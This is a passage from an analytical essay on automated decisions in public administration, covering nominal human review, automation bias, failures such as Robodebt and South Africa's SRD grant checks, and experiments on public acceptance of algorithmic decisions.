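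Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, however, and a reviewer can't check whether a defendant will commit a crime. Errors in bound decisions are sometimes easier to see. If a system reads the warehouse worker's monthly wages as $18,000, an examiner can compare the figure with her payslip. Such review could have a high *c* and a very low *s*, though a second program might compare them just as well.

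### Nominal review and how to detect it

Human involvement is nominal when a person formally makes or approves a decision but has no real influence on it. Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once*, an opinion piece on automation in British public services, describes an Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruling on drivers whom Uber had dismissed by algorithm. The court found no meaningful human input, partly because the employees involved did not necessarily know enough to change the outcome.

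*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) uses how often reviewers reject a system's results to judge whether human oversight of American welfare systems is real. This measure works for a poor system, because a reviewer who never disagrees with it can't be paying attention. But when a system is very good, the rejection rate can't distinguish a perfect reviewer from a useless one. If a system makes 10 errors in 1,000 claims, a perfect reviewer rejects those 10 results. A reviewer who rejects 10 results at random has the same rejection rate, but will probably catch none of the errors and create 10 more.

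An agency would learn more by planting claims with known errors among the real ones and counting how many its reviewers caught. It would also have to recheck a sample of the reviewers' overrides to see how many had replaced a correct result with a wrong one.

### How working conditions shape review

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses an automated tool to help process claims for Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose disability or illness limits their work. Claimants describe their condition in their own words, and the tool matches the description to an official list. An agent then reviews the case and decides the claim. According to *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching*, DWP's public record of the tool, an earlier version compared spellings and got 35 percent of matches right. It matched "chronic fatigue" to chronic renal failure,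 for example. A language model that replaced it in 2024 got 87 percent right in a test on 360 samples, and the department later put its monthly average at 91.4 percent.

Agents could easily stop checking the tool's matches now that only about one in twelve is wrong, compared with about two in three in the old version. DWP acknowledges the risk that the review isn't meaningful. It has trained staff not to simply accept the result, and the screen gives them a task to check the code for the condition. DWP also planned to have staff verify a sample of live matches, but this had not happened by February 2025 because the operations side seemed content with the tool's accuracy. If the 91.4 percent accuracy figure comes from agents' own corrections, it counts every wrong match they overlooked as correct.

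The department says the tool, across both versions, has saved 42,500 hours over 780,000 cases, or a little over three minutes per case. Agents would use up much of that saving if they read every description closely enough to match it themselves, so the department's safeguard conflicts with its reason for having the tool.

A Dutch city uses a rule-based system called Avola to help caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. Officially, the caseworker has the final say. For *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues held workshops on the system with city staff, ombudsmen and civil society groups. A legal adviser from one of those groups pointed out that the city's public register can't show the conditions in which caseworkers decide, such as whether they are short of time or must justify any departure from Avola in a report that quality assurance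 staff then check. No caseworkers took part, so the workshops didn't establish whether they work under these conditions.

If the concern is accurate, a caseworker can click to agree with Avola but to disagree must write a report that a colleague will inspect. A tired caseworker would let some errors through. But requiring a report would discourage careless overrides, and with a very accurate system that could matter more. Whether the requirement does more good than harm depends on how often Avola is wrong, which the city doesn't track. Its impact assessment describes errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

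A recommendation can also change how risky a decision is for the person who makes it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. One plausible reason is that a judge who releases someone on a tool's advice has less to fear if the defendant commits a crime. A benefits examiner may likewise feel safer following a system's recommendation to refuse a claim than paying it and having to explain why to a supervisor.

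### Whether better training, time or design could rescue review

Defenders of human review can fairly reply that most of these experiments tested hurried people with poor tools. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), reviewers need to know that they may override the system, receive training that includes cases with known errors, see how confident the system is, and face no harm to their careers if overriding slows them down. Few participants in these studies had all of this.

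Green accepts that how much such measures can help is an open question. In some experiments, results improved when people made a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's. Training reduces automation bias but hasn't eliminated it, even when researchers explicitly told people to verify the system's output. In some studies, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and in the 2024 meta-analysis they made no significant difference. In the 2026 update, people gained more from AI when its output came with explanations, but this may reflect other features of those experiments.

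More time would help an examiner who has five minutes for a long file, but not necessarily one who has read everything and still judges less accurately than the system. The agency could pick its best reviewers, as the bail study suggests, but it would first have to identify them. If their advantage came from information missing from the file, the agency could also collect that information and give it to the system.

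Having people decide independently is more promising. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups combining people and AI models did better than either alone, because the people and the models made different mistakes. Automation bias can't arise in such a group because nobody checks anyone else's answer. But to get this benefit, an agency would have to pay someone to decide every claim from scratch.

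Human review would also need a way to settle disagreements between the system and the examiner. Suppose the system is wrong on 10 of 1,000 claims and the examiner on 100, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 108 claims, and the system will be right on 99 of them. A senior official who settles the disagreements improves on the system only by getting more than 99 of the 108 right. Some officials may do so, especially if knowing where the two disagree helps them find the error.

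The agency could also send people only the claims most likely to be wrong. Suppose it selects 5,000 of 100,000 claims, and those 5,000 contain half of the system's 1,000 errors. Then 10 percent of the selected claims are wrong. If reviewers correct 30 percent of those errors, they can spoil up to 3.3 percent of the correct results before review does more harm than good, compared with 0.3 percent when they review every claim. This depends on the system reliably flagging the results it is likely to get wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), an experiment on AI for public services, makes the related point that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, though it didn't test the reviewers.

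In the update on generative AI, too, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. For example, an examiner could interview the claimant and record her answers while the system applies the rules. Better conditions could make human work more useful, but the strongest evidence supports giving people different work from the system's rather than asking them to approve every result.

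### What the experiments leave out

None of these trials had benefits or immigration officials review a system that was wrong only 1 percent of the time. At that error rate, even a large trial would contain few errors for reviewers to catch, so *c* would be hard to measure. Most experiments also keep the AI's accuracy constant. In a real agency, an update might make a system refuse everyone with a certain kind of pension, and a caseworker who saw 30 such refusals in a week might report the problem. Experiments that score one case at a time would not measure this benefit of human review.

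The experiments also provide little evidence about effects over years. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their results don't show how working with AI affects whether people learn or retain skills. Reviewing claims might keep examiners in practice, or their skills might decline because they no longer decide claims from scratch.

Review can serve purposes other than accuracy. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, connects human oversight with accountability, empathy and preventing discrimination. TechDispatch (2025), a European data protection publication, treats oversight as a safeguard for fundamental rights, partly because people may not know that a machine is deciding about them. Even a reviewer who corrected no errors might still be someone a claimant could talk to or a court could question.

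Nominal review does little to serve these purposes, because they require a reviewer who has actually considered the case. Not all of them require someone to check every result before it takes effect, and review on appeal might be enough for some. A person can also listen to the warehouse worker without having the power to reverse a correct decision on a hunch. If an agency gives reviewers that power for the sake of accountability or empathy, it should measure how many errors they add, because those errors will harm claimants.

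## The record of systems already in use

Researchers running experiments choose the task and usually know the right answers, while managers in a real agency also choose the rule, the data and what happens to people who object. Much of the harm in the best-known failures of automated government came from those choices, so a more accurate system would have prevented only some of it.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had under-reported their wages while on benefits. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* reports that 526,000 people received debt notices.

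People on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, but the agency checked those reports against the tax office's records of their wages for the whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software divided the yearly wages by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the agency asked for evidence that the person had not under-reported, and demanded money back if they failed to provide it.

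Suppose a man is out of work for the first half of the year and truthfully reports earning nothing. He then finds a job at $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming.

| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Real wages per fortnight | $0 | $2,000 |
| Wages he reported | $0 | None, as he had stopped claiming |
| Yearly wages of $26,000 divided by 26 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

He now appears to have hidden $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when he was on benefits. Suppose for simplicity that the benefit is $550 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. Someone earning $1,000 a fortnight would be entitled to $550 − 0.5 × $900 = $100. The agency therefore concludes that it overpaid him by $450 a fortnight and demands 13 × $450 = $5,850, although he owes nothing.

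His situation was common, as most unemployed people and students on benefits received them for only part of the year. About 500,000 people started receiving Newstart, then the main unemployment benefit, during the 2015–16 financial year, and 325,000 stopped, according to The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

The software did what its designers intended. An official dividing the same wages by 26 on paper would have demanded the same $5,850. Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* records that one early version of the programme was called the "PAYG Manual Intervention Process" (PAYG is the system for withholding tax from wages). An official or a machine with the man's payslips would have found no debt, but the scheme left it to the people it accused to supply that information.

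Officials had several chances to stop the scheme. In 2014 government lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with social security law, but the proposal that went to the cabinet in March 2015 left out both the averaging and the legal problem. In 2017 the Ombudsman investigated and concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in March 2026 that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues while they prepared the cabinet proposal, and that another official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. It cleared the other four people it investigated, and said it lacked enough admissible evidence to refer either official for prosecution.

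Tribunal members also rejected income averaging in numerous individual appeals, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The agency stopped using the method only after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said in September 2019 that aspects of it broke the law.

Bednarz and Zalnieriute (2023) report in *Automated States* that external tribunals corrected only 0.05 percent of robodebts. An agency that treated reversals on appeal as its error rate could have called the scheme 99.95 percent accurate.

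Robodebt had cost the Australian government more than A$2.4 billion by June 2026, when a court approved the country's largest class action settlement, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That is more than the total of the unlawful debts. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people are due compensation.

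### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults with little or no income. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23. Since April 2022, people have had to apply online, and software has checked their means.

The High Court judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025) describes two checks. One searches government databases, including tax, student aid and unemployment insurance records, for signs that the applicant has other support. Both sides accepted that these databases were unreliable because the government did not update them regularly. People remained listed after their circumstances had changed.

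The other check counts every deposit into the applicant's bank account as income. Anyone who receives more than R624 in a month fails. Suppose a woman with no income lets a neighbour, who has no bank account, receive R700 through hers. She fails the check, even if she hands over all of the money the same day. The regulations also barred new evidence on appeal, so she could not prove whose money it was. The government admitted in court that this appeal process was too narrow.

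In January 2025 Twala declared both checks and the online-only rule unconstitutional. Twala defined income as money people receive regularly from work or investments, which excludes the neighbour's R700, and found that the government had used these barriers to save money. The state estimated that 18.3 million people qualified but budgeted for only 10.5 million.

Nobody has established how many refusals were wrong. The organisations that brought the case cited a 2021 research report that suggested a false rejection rate of 35 percent, or about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. The researchers inferred this from how old the unemployment data was and how often people move in and out of work, and the court made no finding on the figure. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social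 grant* (2026) attributes the fall to the new digital process, but the government lowered the income threshold from R595 to R350 at the same time, so some of the people who lost approval no longer qualified.

It is also unclear whether officials would have done better. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that at the appeal hearing in August 2026, the government's lawyer said the online system reached 15 million people a month and that staff could never match this. If that is right, the realistic alternatives to the bank check are a better automated check or trusting what applicants say, with officials available for people who dispute the result.

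Human review was already formally available, because the minister appoints an independent tribunal to decide appeals. The lawyer for the two organisations told the court that people lodge a million appeals a month and lose 99 percent of them. That rate could equally mean that nearly all the first decisions were correct or, as the organisations argue, that the tribunal consulted the same faulty data and reached the same result. The government replied that rejected applicants receive reasons and can correct their entries in the databases.

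The government wanted every deposit to count as income, so even a perfectly accurate system would have refused the woman with R700 in her account. Such a system might also have found deposits that the existing check missed. A system that could distinguish a neighbour's money from wages would have helped her only if the government had wanted to exclude such money. The government told the court that excluding money that was not regular income could add as much as R60 billion a year to the cost of the grant.

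Some of the harm was unrelated to the software's accuracy. People who have no phone or internet connection never apply, so the software can't approve them. Between 10 and 15 percent of the people it did approve went unpaid each month.

The government's appeal to the Supreme Court of Appeal concerns money and the powers of the courts as much as automation. Treasury argued that it could not afford the wider grant that the High Court's order would require. A judge asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online (Damons, *South Africa*, 2026). The court had not ruled by 25 November. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reported that day that about 8 million people were receiving the grant and that the government had extended it until March 2028.

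### Home care in Arkansas

Until 2016, a nurse visited disabled people in Arkansas at home to assess how much care they needed. Hoping to save money, the state's Department of Human Services then hired a company to build an algorithm to decide this instead. Calo and Citron report that the algorithm cut an amputee's care because he had "no foot problems". Some severely disabled people spent hours alone without food, medicine or a way to reach the toilet.

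Calo and Citron say the system harmed nearly half of the state's recipients of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The figure probably refers to people in the home care programme, since most Medicaid recipients don't receive home care. A federal court ordered the state to stop using the system after officials admitted they did not know how it worked. The company and the algorithm's creators couldn't or wouldn't explain it either.

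The system was almost certainly worse than nurses at cases like the amputee's, since a nurse in the room could see that he had no foot problems because of the amputation. Nobody seems to have compared the system with nurses on ordinary cases, where nurses might have disagreed with one another. A more accurate system could largely have prevented this failure, because the aim of matching care to need was lawful and the algorithm did it badly. But if the state had also wanted to spend less than people needed, accuracy would not have protected them.

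Colorado's benefits software had a similar fault. It ended Medicaid coverage for breast cancer patients by applying income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised. Staff were involved throughout, and the software required them to ask applicants whether they were "beggars", though no law required the question. Correct programming would have prevented these errors, and staff might have prevented them too if they had had the power to ignore the program. Bednarz and Zalnieriute describe how caseworkers in Ontario developed complicated workarounds to regain some of their discretion after welfare software displaced them as the real decision-makers.

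### False fraud accusations in Michigan and the Netherlands

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud, often without an official considering the case. The state later accepted that most of these automated findings were wrong. Fraud usually requires intent, which a mismatch between two records can't establish. A careful official would have asked the claimant what had happened before calling it fraud, and a well-designed system would have required the same step. In this case, better decisions would have prevented most of the harm.

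The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters and demanded repayments that ruined many of them. A model trained on earlier cases, which used nationality as a factor, helped choose which claims to check, but officials decided the claims and issued the demands. For years they also read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, such as a missing payment towards the childcare bill, and the country's highest administrative court agreed until 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

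If the law, as officials read it, took €10,000 from a family that had failed to pay €200, a more accurate model could have ruined more families by finding every unpaid €200. Removing nationality from the model would have spread the burden more fairly, but the demands would have been just as harsh. Human review did not help much either, because the reviewers applied the same rule.

### Automation that has caused less trouble

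The agency behind Robodebt had automated much of its work long before 2015. Bednarz and Zalnieriute say early digitisation made the agency considerably more efficient and protected it from some of the worst errors as it lost experienced staff. They blame Robodebt on a rush to go digital and on failures of governance, design and legality.

Robodebt differed from routine automation partly because its data fit the legal question less well. German income tax depends mainly on what someone earned over the whole year, so a tax office can use a yearly wage figure as it stands. Robodebt used the same kind of figure to estimate what people earned in individual fortnights. German taxpayers can also ask for an official to look at their case before the office decides.

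Sweden's student aid programme faces a problem closer to Robodebt's, because students' incomes also vary over the year. According to Bednarz and Zalnieriute, its case officers explained discrepancies and gave students an immediate chance to correct wrong information. Australia did not adequately explain how it had calculated the debts it claimed. The Swedish programme therefore used people where the records were least reliable, and did not need them to repeat the calculations.

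Estonia uses its records to find people who qualify. When parents register a birth, the social insurance board offers them family benefits without waiting for an application. South Africa searched its databases mainly for reasons to refuse applicants, so an outdated record could leave someone without money for food. In Estonia, an outdated record might cause a missed offer or a wrongful grant, but a parent who was missed could still apply.

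The lack of scandal doesn't prove that these systems are accurate. Suppose a tax office assesses a million people automatically and overcharges 20,000 of them by €30 each. If one in 100 of those people notices and complains, the office will receive only one complaint for every 5,000 assessments, even though one in 50 assessments was wrong.

### Learned systems

Most of these failures involved fixed rules. A learned system that refused people a benefit on its own would be better evidence about AI, but the systems in the recent examples don't do this. Agents at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions still decide the claims that its language model helps to process, and Nevada's plan keeps a human referee. An authority could use such a system in 2025 or 2026 without announcing it, so the lack of a prominent case doesn't mean that none exists.

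Tools that sort unemployed people come closer to making decisions without human involvement. Australia's Job Seeker Classification Instrument uses logistic regression, a simple statistical method fitted to past data, to predict who will stay unemployed for a long time. The result affects how much help people get and what they must do to keep their benefits. When Bednarz and Zalnieriute's book appeared in 2023, caseworkers had little scope to override the result, although a health professional could reassess someone with special difficulties. The tool can place a person in a programme whose rules they then fail to meet, though it doesn't itself refuse anyone a benefit.

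Predictions like these are much more accurate than sorting people at random, but that is a low standard. Caseworkers also misclassify people. They claim to understand better why someone is out of work, though this may not make their predictions more accurate. A tool in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, uses machine learning to improve accuracy. A study found that it was 2.6 times as likely to wrongly label a jobseeker as being at high risk of long-term unemployment if they were born abroad. The label helps people if it gets them training they want sooner, but harms them if it forces them into a punitive work scheme. Caseworkers in Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia use similar tools but keep control of the decision.

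Some authorities have abandoned automated systems before they could do much harm. Australia's disability insurance agency piloted Nadia, a chatbot meant to take over some of its work with clients and respond to their emotions. The agency dropped it because "one incorrect decision may disrupt a person's ability to live a normal life". In 2021 it also shelved a plan to score applicants and assign each of them one of 400 standard support packages. The plan was partly meant to reduce the advantage of people who could afford good medical reports, so dropping it also had a drawback. Nadia used much weaker technology than current language models, so the agency's decision to drop it is poor evidence of what those models could do.

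### What a record of scandals leaves out

Comparing scandals makes machines look worse than officials, even if the machines make fewer errors, because governments hold inquiries when many people suffer in the same way. One faulty rule harmed hundreds of thousands of Australians, who could compare their letters, find lawyers and sue together. If 10,000 officials each wrongly refuse a few claimants for different reasons, the total number of victims may be just as large, but they have little in common and nobody sets up a royal commission.

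The same bias can also hide a machine's errors. If a system wrongly refuses 2 percent of claimants for reasons that vary from case to case, it may never attract an inquiry. Robodebt's victims were unusually well placed to detect the error because they knew when they had worked. If a language model misreads one page in 1,000 pages of medical records and refuses a claim, the claimant may have no idea that it made a mistake.

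These cases are also weak evidence of how accurate AI can be, because both systems relied on simple arithmetic. South Africa's bank check only compares deposits with R624, and Australia's Robodebt scheme divided annual income by 26. Wits University's article nevertheless presents the South African case as a warning about AI. A modern model that could read payslips and ask about an unusual deposit might have avoided both errors, if the agencies had allowed it to.

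The record is more informative about the agencies, and it includes problems that better software would not remove. Australian officials continued the scheme after lawyers and tribunals had objected. South Africa's government had a financial reason to keep a check that refused too many people. Dutch officials and judges spent years enforcing a rule that ruined families.

An agency's own assurance is also weak evidence that its system is reliable. Daily Maverick (2026) reports that South Africa's Department of Social Development called the bank check "one of the most effective and accurate mechanisms" for assessing applicants' means. The check may well have recorded deposits accurately, but the legal test was whether people could support themselves, and an accurate total of their deposits didn't show that.

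## What citizens accept

Even if an agency proved that its system was reliable, the public might not want it. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) presented 1,198 people with cases about tax, welfare and bail. Of these people, 49 percent said the government should use less AI and 19 percent said it should use more.

These answers are weak evidence of whether citizens would accept a machine that makes fewer errors than officials, because respondents may have imagined one that makes more. Respondents may also have imagined different kinds of AI from one another. Rystrøm and colleagues found that even researchers in public administration often fail to specify which kind of AI system they are studying. Experiments that give participants the machine's error rate are more useful, but there are few of them and they all use hypothetical decisions.

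### When people know the error rate

Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, asked about 9,000 Americans to compare pairs of decision-makers for either pretrial release or bank loans. Respondents saw how often each decision-maker's mistakes led to crimes or unpaid loans, and how often each wrongly jailed white and minority people or refused them loans. The researchers drew these figures at random from the same ranges for humans and algorithms, so neither performed better on average. When a human was paired with an algorithm, respondents chose the human 7.6 percentage points more often for pretrial release and 4.3 points more often for loans.

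Better performance could outweigh respondents' preference for human decision-makers. They would have chosen an algorithm as often as an otherwise identical human if the crime rate under the algorithm was eight percentage points lower. An agency that already does well would struggle to achieve that margin. If its officials wrongly refuse 5 percent of claims, even a perfect machine could lower that rate by only five points.

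The averages also hide disagreement among respondents. In the pretrial scenario, a third of them believed that real algorithms are both fairer than humans and better at preventing crime, and they chose the algorithm 56 percent of the time. Another 40 percent believed the same of humans, and chose the human 63 percent of the time. Some of the preference for humans may therefore come from doubt about algorithms' performance that the figures on the screen did not remove.

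In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (2025), Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan asked people in the US and the UK whether a public servant or an AI program should decide benefit claims, on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). When the two were equally fast and accurate, British respondents averaged 45.4, a slight preference for the public servant.

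Respondents would also give up some accuracy for speed. For each week saved, Americans on average tolerated 2.4 percentage points more wrongful refusals, and British respondents tolerated five points more. The difference may come from the scenarios, since the normal wait was eight weeks in the American one and four in the British one. The AI in these experiments was never more accurate than officials, but many people who would accept a less accurate AI because it is faster would probably also accept one that was faster and more accurate.

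Job seekers cared much more about human involvement. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 Americans to choose between hiring systems that wrongly rejected 10, 20 or 30 percent of qualified applicants. Respondents were 27 percentage points more likely to choose a system if a human made the final decision after the AI had suggested or screened candidates than if the AI decided alone. Cutting the error rate from 30 to 10 percent had almost the same effect. Respondents therefore found an AI that decided alone and wrongly rejected 10 percent about as attractive as a system that wrongly rejected 30 percent but left the final decision to a human.

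The preference may have been stronger because the job seekers were thinking about their own applications, while Bansak and Paulson's respondents were judging decisions about other people. The job seekers could also choose to have a human and an AI together. But hiring is a private decision, and even the best system in the experiment made too many mistakes to count as highly reliable.

Some people may reject automated decisions however low the error rate. In a 2018 study by Binns and colleagues, which Huq quotes, some participants thought "the very idea of an algorithmic system making an important decision" based on past data was unfair.

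### Hearings, reasons and a human signature

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports an experiment in which 1,710 Americans read about a man who loses a dispute over a $2,500 camera, is denied bail, or receives the longest possible sentence for manslaughter. Some participants read that a human had made the decision and others that an algorithm had, and both were described as highly competent. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's. In a second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, the gap was 0.58 points.

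In the bail experiment, letting the defendant speak at a hearing raised the fairness rating by 0.29, and making the reasoning easy to follow raised it by 0.30. Both changes helped the algorithm about as much as the human judge. Together they roughly made up for the algorithm's lower rating, so participants rated an algorithm that offered both no less fair than a human who offered neither. A human who offered both would still be rated fairer than the algorithm. An authority could therefore use hearings and clear explanations to make an algorithm seem as fair as officials who decide on paper and explain little, but not as fair as officials who already listen and explain.

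Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia also estimated why people rated the algorithm lower. Beliefs about its accuracy accounted for 29 percent of the gap, beliefs about its thoroughness for 27 percent, and beliefs about whether John felt he had a chance to speak for only 2 percent. These estimates depend on strong assumptions about how the beliefs affect one another. If the estimates are roughly right, convincing people that the algorithm is accurate would narrow the gap but leave most of it.

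An experiment in Germany is closer to the work of administrative authorities. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people letters with decisions about an asylum seeker's transfer to another centre, a daycare place and a university place. Some letters had a human signature, while others said the decision was fully automated. When the letters gave no reasons, the automated decisions scored 0.58 points lower than the human ones on a seven-point scale. When the letters explained the individual result, for example that the daycare centres a mother had named were full, the gap shrank to 0.17 points. Automated decisions explained this way scored about 0.6 points higher than human decisions without reasons.

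Even letters whose only stated reason was that the authority had followed the "applicable regulations" raised the rating of human decisions by 0.39 and of automated ones by 0.30, although they gave applicants nothing to check or dispute.

Token human involvement can have a similar effect. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration with 7,651 people. Participants generally rated a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation as no less fair than a human deciding alone, even when the human barely examined the recommendation. Among Black liberals, human involvement closed only part of the gap in perceived fairness between AI and human decisions. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), an experiment with 264 people, also found that participants viewed mixed human–AI decisions much like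 human ones.

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed system look legitimate. Nevada's plan to give referees five minutes for each ruling might reassure the public even if the referees corrected nothing.

### Stakes, outcomes, trust and appeal

The evidence is mixed on whether people resist machines more when more is at stake. In the John Smith experiments, the gap was not clearly larger for a prison sentence than for a camera refund. Bansak and Paulson found a stronger preference for human decisions on pretrial release than on loans, though those decisions also differ in who makes them and what they are for. *From institutional trust to AI adoption*, a study of digital public services in China, cites research in which support fell as automation was extended to sensitive permit decisions.

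The outcome probably matters too. John Smith always lost, so his story can't show whether people mind a machine that decides in their favour. Wang and colleagues cite older research in which fair procedure mattered most to people who got a bad result. If that also applies to decisions made by machines, the public would accept automated approvals more easily than automated refusals.

Trust in an authority can affect whether people accept its use of AI, and that use can change their trust. In the Chinese study, support for AI in public services was linked to trust in institutions and to visible supervision of the system. Dong and colleagues asked British respondents how replacing public servants with a particular AI program would change their trust in the government. Respondents who were less willing to let a program decide expected to lose more trust. The expected loss was more closely related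 to the program's extra errors than to its speed.

Familiarity has not reliably made people more comfortable with decisions by AI. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a two-wave survey covering decisions from loans to the release of prisoners, found that people had become less willing to accept AI decisions. Wang and colleagues found little sign that job seekers with experience of AI evaluation felt differently from those without it about having a human involved.

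The results on appeals conflict. Job seekers were 16 percentage points more likely to choose a system if a human would re-examine rejections on request. Dong and colleagues told some British respondents that claimants could seek redress from a human, but found no detectable effect on the respondents' willingness to accept AI. The job seekers compared systems with and without an appeal side by side, which may have made the appeal more noticeable.

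Being able to appeal made a system more attractive to job seekers by about the same amount whether it wrongly rejected 10 or 30 percent of qualified applicants. If they valued appeals only for correcting errors, appeals should have mattered more to them at the higher error rate. For example, if half of all wrongly rejected applicants won on appeal, appeals would reverse 15 wrongful rejections per 100 qualified applicants at the higher rate and 5 at the lower. Job seekers may have valued being able to challenge a decision for its own sake, as some of the moral arguments for a hearing suggest. They may also have doubted that appeals would work well in a system that made so many mistakes.

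### Flint and the limits of public opinion

Legitimacy can be perceived or justified. *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* describes sociological legitimacy as citizens acknowledging a government's right to rule. This is perceived legitimacy, and surveys can measure it. A government has justified legitimacy if it really is entitled to use its power as it does. Surveys can't establish this, because people are sometimes wrong about what they accept or reject.

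The city of Flint stopped using an effective tool for finding defective water pipes because of community pressure. This may be an example of people rejecting something they had good reason to keep. Suppose a crew digs up 100 pipes a week, and 70 are defective when the crew uses the tool but only 20 when people decide where to dig. Each week without the tool would leave another 50 defective pipes in the ground, some of them serving households that never objected to the tool.

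The crew could check the tool's choices by looking at the pipes, so fear of hidden errors would have been a poor reason to drop it. Residents might reasonably have wanted to know why the crew skipped their street, but the city could have told them and kept the tool. The comparison with benefits decisions is limited, because choosing where to dig doesn't decide anyone's legal rights. Still, the pressure on the city did not by itself show that using the tool wronged anyone.

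People can also approve of safeguards that do not protect them, such as the empty reasons in the German letters. Public opinion changes too, so if acceptance were enough to justify an automated system, the system could lose its justification from one survey to the next even if it worked exactly as before.

The general public may also approve of a system that the people who depend on it dislike. About a fifth of the Americans in Dong and colleagues' first experiment received welfare benefits, and they rated AI decisions 5.9 points lower than non-claimants did. The average for the whole sample would therefore be about 1.2 points below the non-claimants' average but 4.7 points above the claimants'. Non-claimants also overestimated how willing claimants were to accept AI, even when researchers paid British non-claimants for accurate guesses.

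Majorities may also care little whether errors fall more heavily on minorities. In the pretrial scenario, Bansak and Paulson's respondents valued removing a 20-point racial gap in wrongful detention about as much as reducing wrongful detention by three points for both groups. *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025) found that support for algorithms designed to equalise results between groups fell sharply as the algorithms became less accurate. Public approval of a reliable system would not answer a complaint from a group that bore most of its remaining errors.

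An authority has to take public opinion seriously even when the public is mistaken. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia point to research linking perceived fairness with obedience to the law, and warn that people may be less willing to follow laws that robot judges administer. *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* reports two experiments with 1,822 people, who recognised that algorithmic judges were cheaper and faster but were less inclined to go to court if one would decide the case.

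Public distrust could cancel the advantage a benefits agency gains from a better system. Suppose that, out of 1,000 eligible people, officials wrongly refuse 50 and a machine wrongly refuses 30. If 21 of the 1,000 don't apply because they distrust the machine, slightly more people will go without the benefit than when officials decided. The agency would have a reason to delay automation or do more to earn trust, even if the distrust was unfounded.

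These experiments measured what people said they would do, and people in need may use a process they object to. Job seekers in Wang and colleagues' study rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 out of 5, but their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. They could at least look for another employer, whereas the warehouse worker can't take her disability claim to another agency, so her application would not show that she accepted being judged by a machine.

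## Conditions proposed for removing the human

Several scholars have proposed conditions under which a machine could make government decisions alone. Some base these conditions on the type of decision, and others on the quality of the machine or the procedure around it. An authority can't determine from public approval which decisions a machine could make alone, or when to return them to officials.

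### Which decisions could qualify

Caputo sorts the work of agencies by how much it depends on facts or on values. Benefit claims, permits and patents mainly require officials to match facts to a legal definition, many thousands of times. Setting an air quality standard requires them to weigh complicated science. Deciding how much privacy to give up for security is a choice between values. Caputo expects AI to help most with matching facts to definitions. Caputo thinks AI shouldn't make the value choices at all, but could show people the downsides of each option and who would bear them.

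Caputo puts disability claims in the fact-matching group, but this is too simple, because the Polish physicians and psychologists who assessed the same cases disagreed mainly about what the law meant. An agency therefore has to sort the questions within each decision as well as the decisions themselves. For example, whether the warehouse worker earned $1,800 last month is a question of fact, but deciding how much doubt about her back should count against her is a value choice until a court or legislature settles it.

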